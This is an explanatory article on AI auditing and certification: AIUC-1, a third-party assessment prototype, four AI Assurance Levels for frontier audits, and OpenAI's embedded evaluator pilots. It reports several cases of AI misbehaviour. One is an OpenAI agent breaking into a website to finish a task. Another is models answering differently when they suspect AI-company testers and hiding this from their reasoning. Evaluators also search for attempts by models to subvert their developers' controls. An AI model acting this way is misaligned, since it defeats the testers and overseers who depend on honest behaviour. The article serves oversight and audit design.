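A certificate for a product could help a buyer more directly. The best-known attempt for AI agents is AIUC-1, a standard from the AI Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for AI agents. Assessors review the applicant's controls, as in a management-system audit, and independent testers test the agent itself. The tests include checks for harmful answers, invented facts and resistance to attack, and the standard calls for new tests at least every three months.

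A test like this could give the shoe retailer the error rate that all the certificates in its file lack. Suppose an independent tester asks the assistant 10,000 refund questions based on the retailer's own returns policy and finds 10 wrong answers. The measured error rate is 0.1%, and the true rate probably lies between 0.05% and 0.18%, so the retailer has good evidence that the assistant meets its 0.2% ceiling.

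That evidence is good until someone changes the policy or the language model. If the error rate rises to 1.5% the day after a quarterly test, and the retailer's shoppers ask 2,000 refund questions a month, they could receive

*2,000 × 3 × 0.015 = 90 wrong answers*

before the next one. The company's own monthly check should catch the fault sooner, so the retailer still depends on how well the company is managed. A buyer should also check that the testers used the product as the buyer will use it. A certified customer-service agent with general instructions may behave quite differently once a retailer connects it to its payment system.

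#### A prototype that joins process and results

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to examine a system's results and the work behind them in a single assessment. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, built four tools:

- a matrix that sets out who should be responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
- interview questions for each group, from leaders and developers to users and the people the system affects
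- a scoring guide, called a maturity matrix, that compares both the process and its results with good practice
- a template for a report with recommendations.

An assessor who used them on the refund assistant would interview the product manager, a retailer and some shoppers, and look at the data, the model and the test results. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is not required to interview shoppers.

The researchers applied the prototype to two real systems, a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is comprehensive, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of the assessment within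 a project matters.

This is encouraging but thin evidence. The people who designed the prototype also ran both trials, and the six experts judged it without having to carry out an assessment themselves. Finding problems is also easier than showing that the systems later did less harm, and the researchers say larger and longer studies have to come first. They also call an assessor "third-party" if he or she is outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. By that definition, someone from another department of the same company might qualify, although ISO/IEC would call that first-party checking.

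### Four levels of assurance

Developers of the most capable models are harder to check because their riskiest system may be one they have not released. Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits, in which independent experts would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decisions and the models it uses only internally.

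The paper grades such audits by how much confidence they justify, in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through the programming interface, plus a little non-public information | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Already |
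| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of training logs, safety documents, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
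| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the infrastructure, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather most of their evidence directly, for example by rerunning some of the company's tests to see whether they get the same results, and they confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring, so auditors see large training runs and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. The paper compares AAL-4 with arms treaty verification and suggests that an agreement between the United States and China might one day need it.

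Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They describe the top two levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The dates in the table depend on large investments, partly because some of the tools do not exist in usable form. For example, there is no reliable way to prove from a data centre's records that nobody has trained a model in secret.

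An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT in June would probably have missed the Medicare breach, because the agent involved was a different system. AAL-2 auditors would have seen some internal logs but might not have sampled the relevant ones. Auditors would have monitored internal models continuously only at AAL-3 and above, and they would still have needed software that could recognise a break-in among billions of runs.

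The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top levels. The longest first audit in the ISO/IEC 42006 rows given earlier takes 37.5 auditor-days, which comes to £45,000 at the invented rate of £1,200 a day. A frontier developer can easily afford either kind of audit. The refund company could not pay for an AAL-1 audit, and its product would not justify one.

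### Pilots inside the developers

The January paper counts a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR had examined a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would commit sabotage.

Outsiders have since gained more access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for the company's pilots: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

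Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will look for signs that models try to subvert the methods their developers use to control them. It will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), looking for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors missed. METR may set its own priorities within that run, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like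 contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms especially clearly. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read internal tests, safety documents and many transcripts of past runs. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will also tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

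By the paper's criteria, these pilots fall between the first two levels. Transluce's pilot has the short duration of AAL-1 but includes access to some documents that belong to AAL-2. Apollo's four months would suit AAL-2, but its pilot covers less than the whole of a company's safety and security. The pilots do, however, cover models in training and internal use, which is where the Medicare breach began.

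Critics say OpenAI has granted less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

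More audits should follow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have told the White House they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies have agreed no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet it by signing a contract on the last day.

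### What a clean test leaves open

Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test server once, it can break into similar servers. If it fails a hundred times, it may be incapable, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time, and someone with a better approach might succeed.

A larger test does not remove the difficulty, because its result holds only for questions like those in the test and only if the model behaves the same way in use. The second condition may not hold. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models respond differently depending on who they think is asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models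 sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, where a tester could notice it, but newer models no longer do.

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to look inside a model for signs that it is holding back. Another remedy is to sample the model's ordinary work, when it is less likely to detect a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko he recommends this. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past work do not help anticipate new problems. Both are right. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the breach by searching old runs, but only after it had happened.

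#### Access and people

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. A management-system certifier can refuse a certificate if a client withholds evidence, which gives the client a commercial reason to provide it. A model evaluator usually has no comparable leverage. OpenAI could turn down every further request from Transluce, and Transluce could only disclose the refusals in its report. That disclosure is still valuable, and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate template has no equivalent.

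Chiodo thinks auditors need to talk to people more than they need documents, but he warns that auditors who are given a desk and a badge and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise staff they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Both also distrust redactions. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove proprietary or security-sensitive material but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Readers would have to trust Anthropic to follow that rule unless the evaluators are allowed to explain publicly how the redactions affect their conclusions, as Apollo and Transluce are.

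Few people can do these audits. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it cannot properly audit a role that none of its members understand. People who know how to train a frontier model can usually earn far more doing that than auditing. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so two evaluators with the same access may test different things and reach conclusions that cannot be compared. ISO/IEC 42006 does set modest minimum requirements for the auditors it covers.

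### What certification still adds

A model evaluation before June might have shown that OpenAI's agent would break into a website to finish a task. It would not have shown how long OpenAI would then take to notice and tell the owner. By Information Age's timeline, the company took up to 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it, so

*54 + 29 = 83 days*

passed before anyone wrote to Services Australia. OpenAI then sent the message to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. It told two of the other three agencies on 18 and 24 September.

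Those delays are failures of management, and a management-system auditor would know to ask who was supposed to review training runs and how soon, who could decide to warn a foreign government, and why that took a month. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on event logs, incident plans and reporting duties. OpenAI says its AI management system covers its models as well as its products, so an auditor could reasonably extend these questions to training if the certificate's scope includes it.

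If OpenAI promised to report such incidents within a week, an auditor at the next surveillance audit could ask for the latest three and compare the date of each incident with the date it was reported. Outside evaluators have no routine follow-up like this. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, and OpenAI could decide against it without losing a certificate.

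A company can also combine the two kinds of check. The refund company's management system could require an independent tester to test the assistant before each new version of the language model goes live, and require the product manager to act on any result above the ceiling. The tester would measure the error rate, which the certifier's auditors are not equipped to do. The auditors would check that every update was tested, that nobody switched testers after a bad result, and that the product manager held back the versions that failed.
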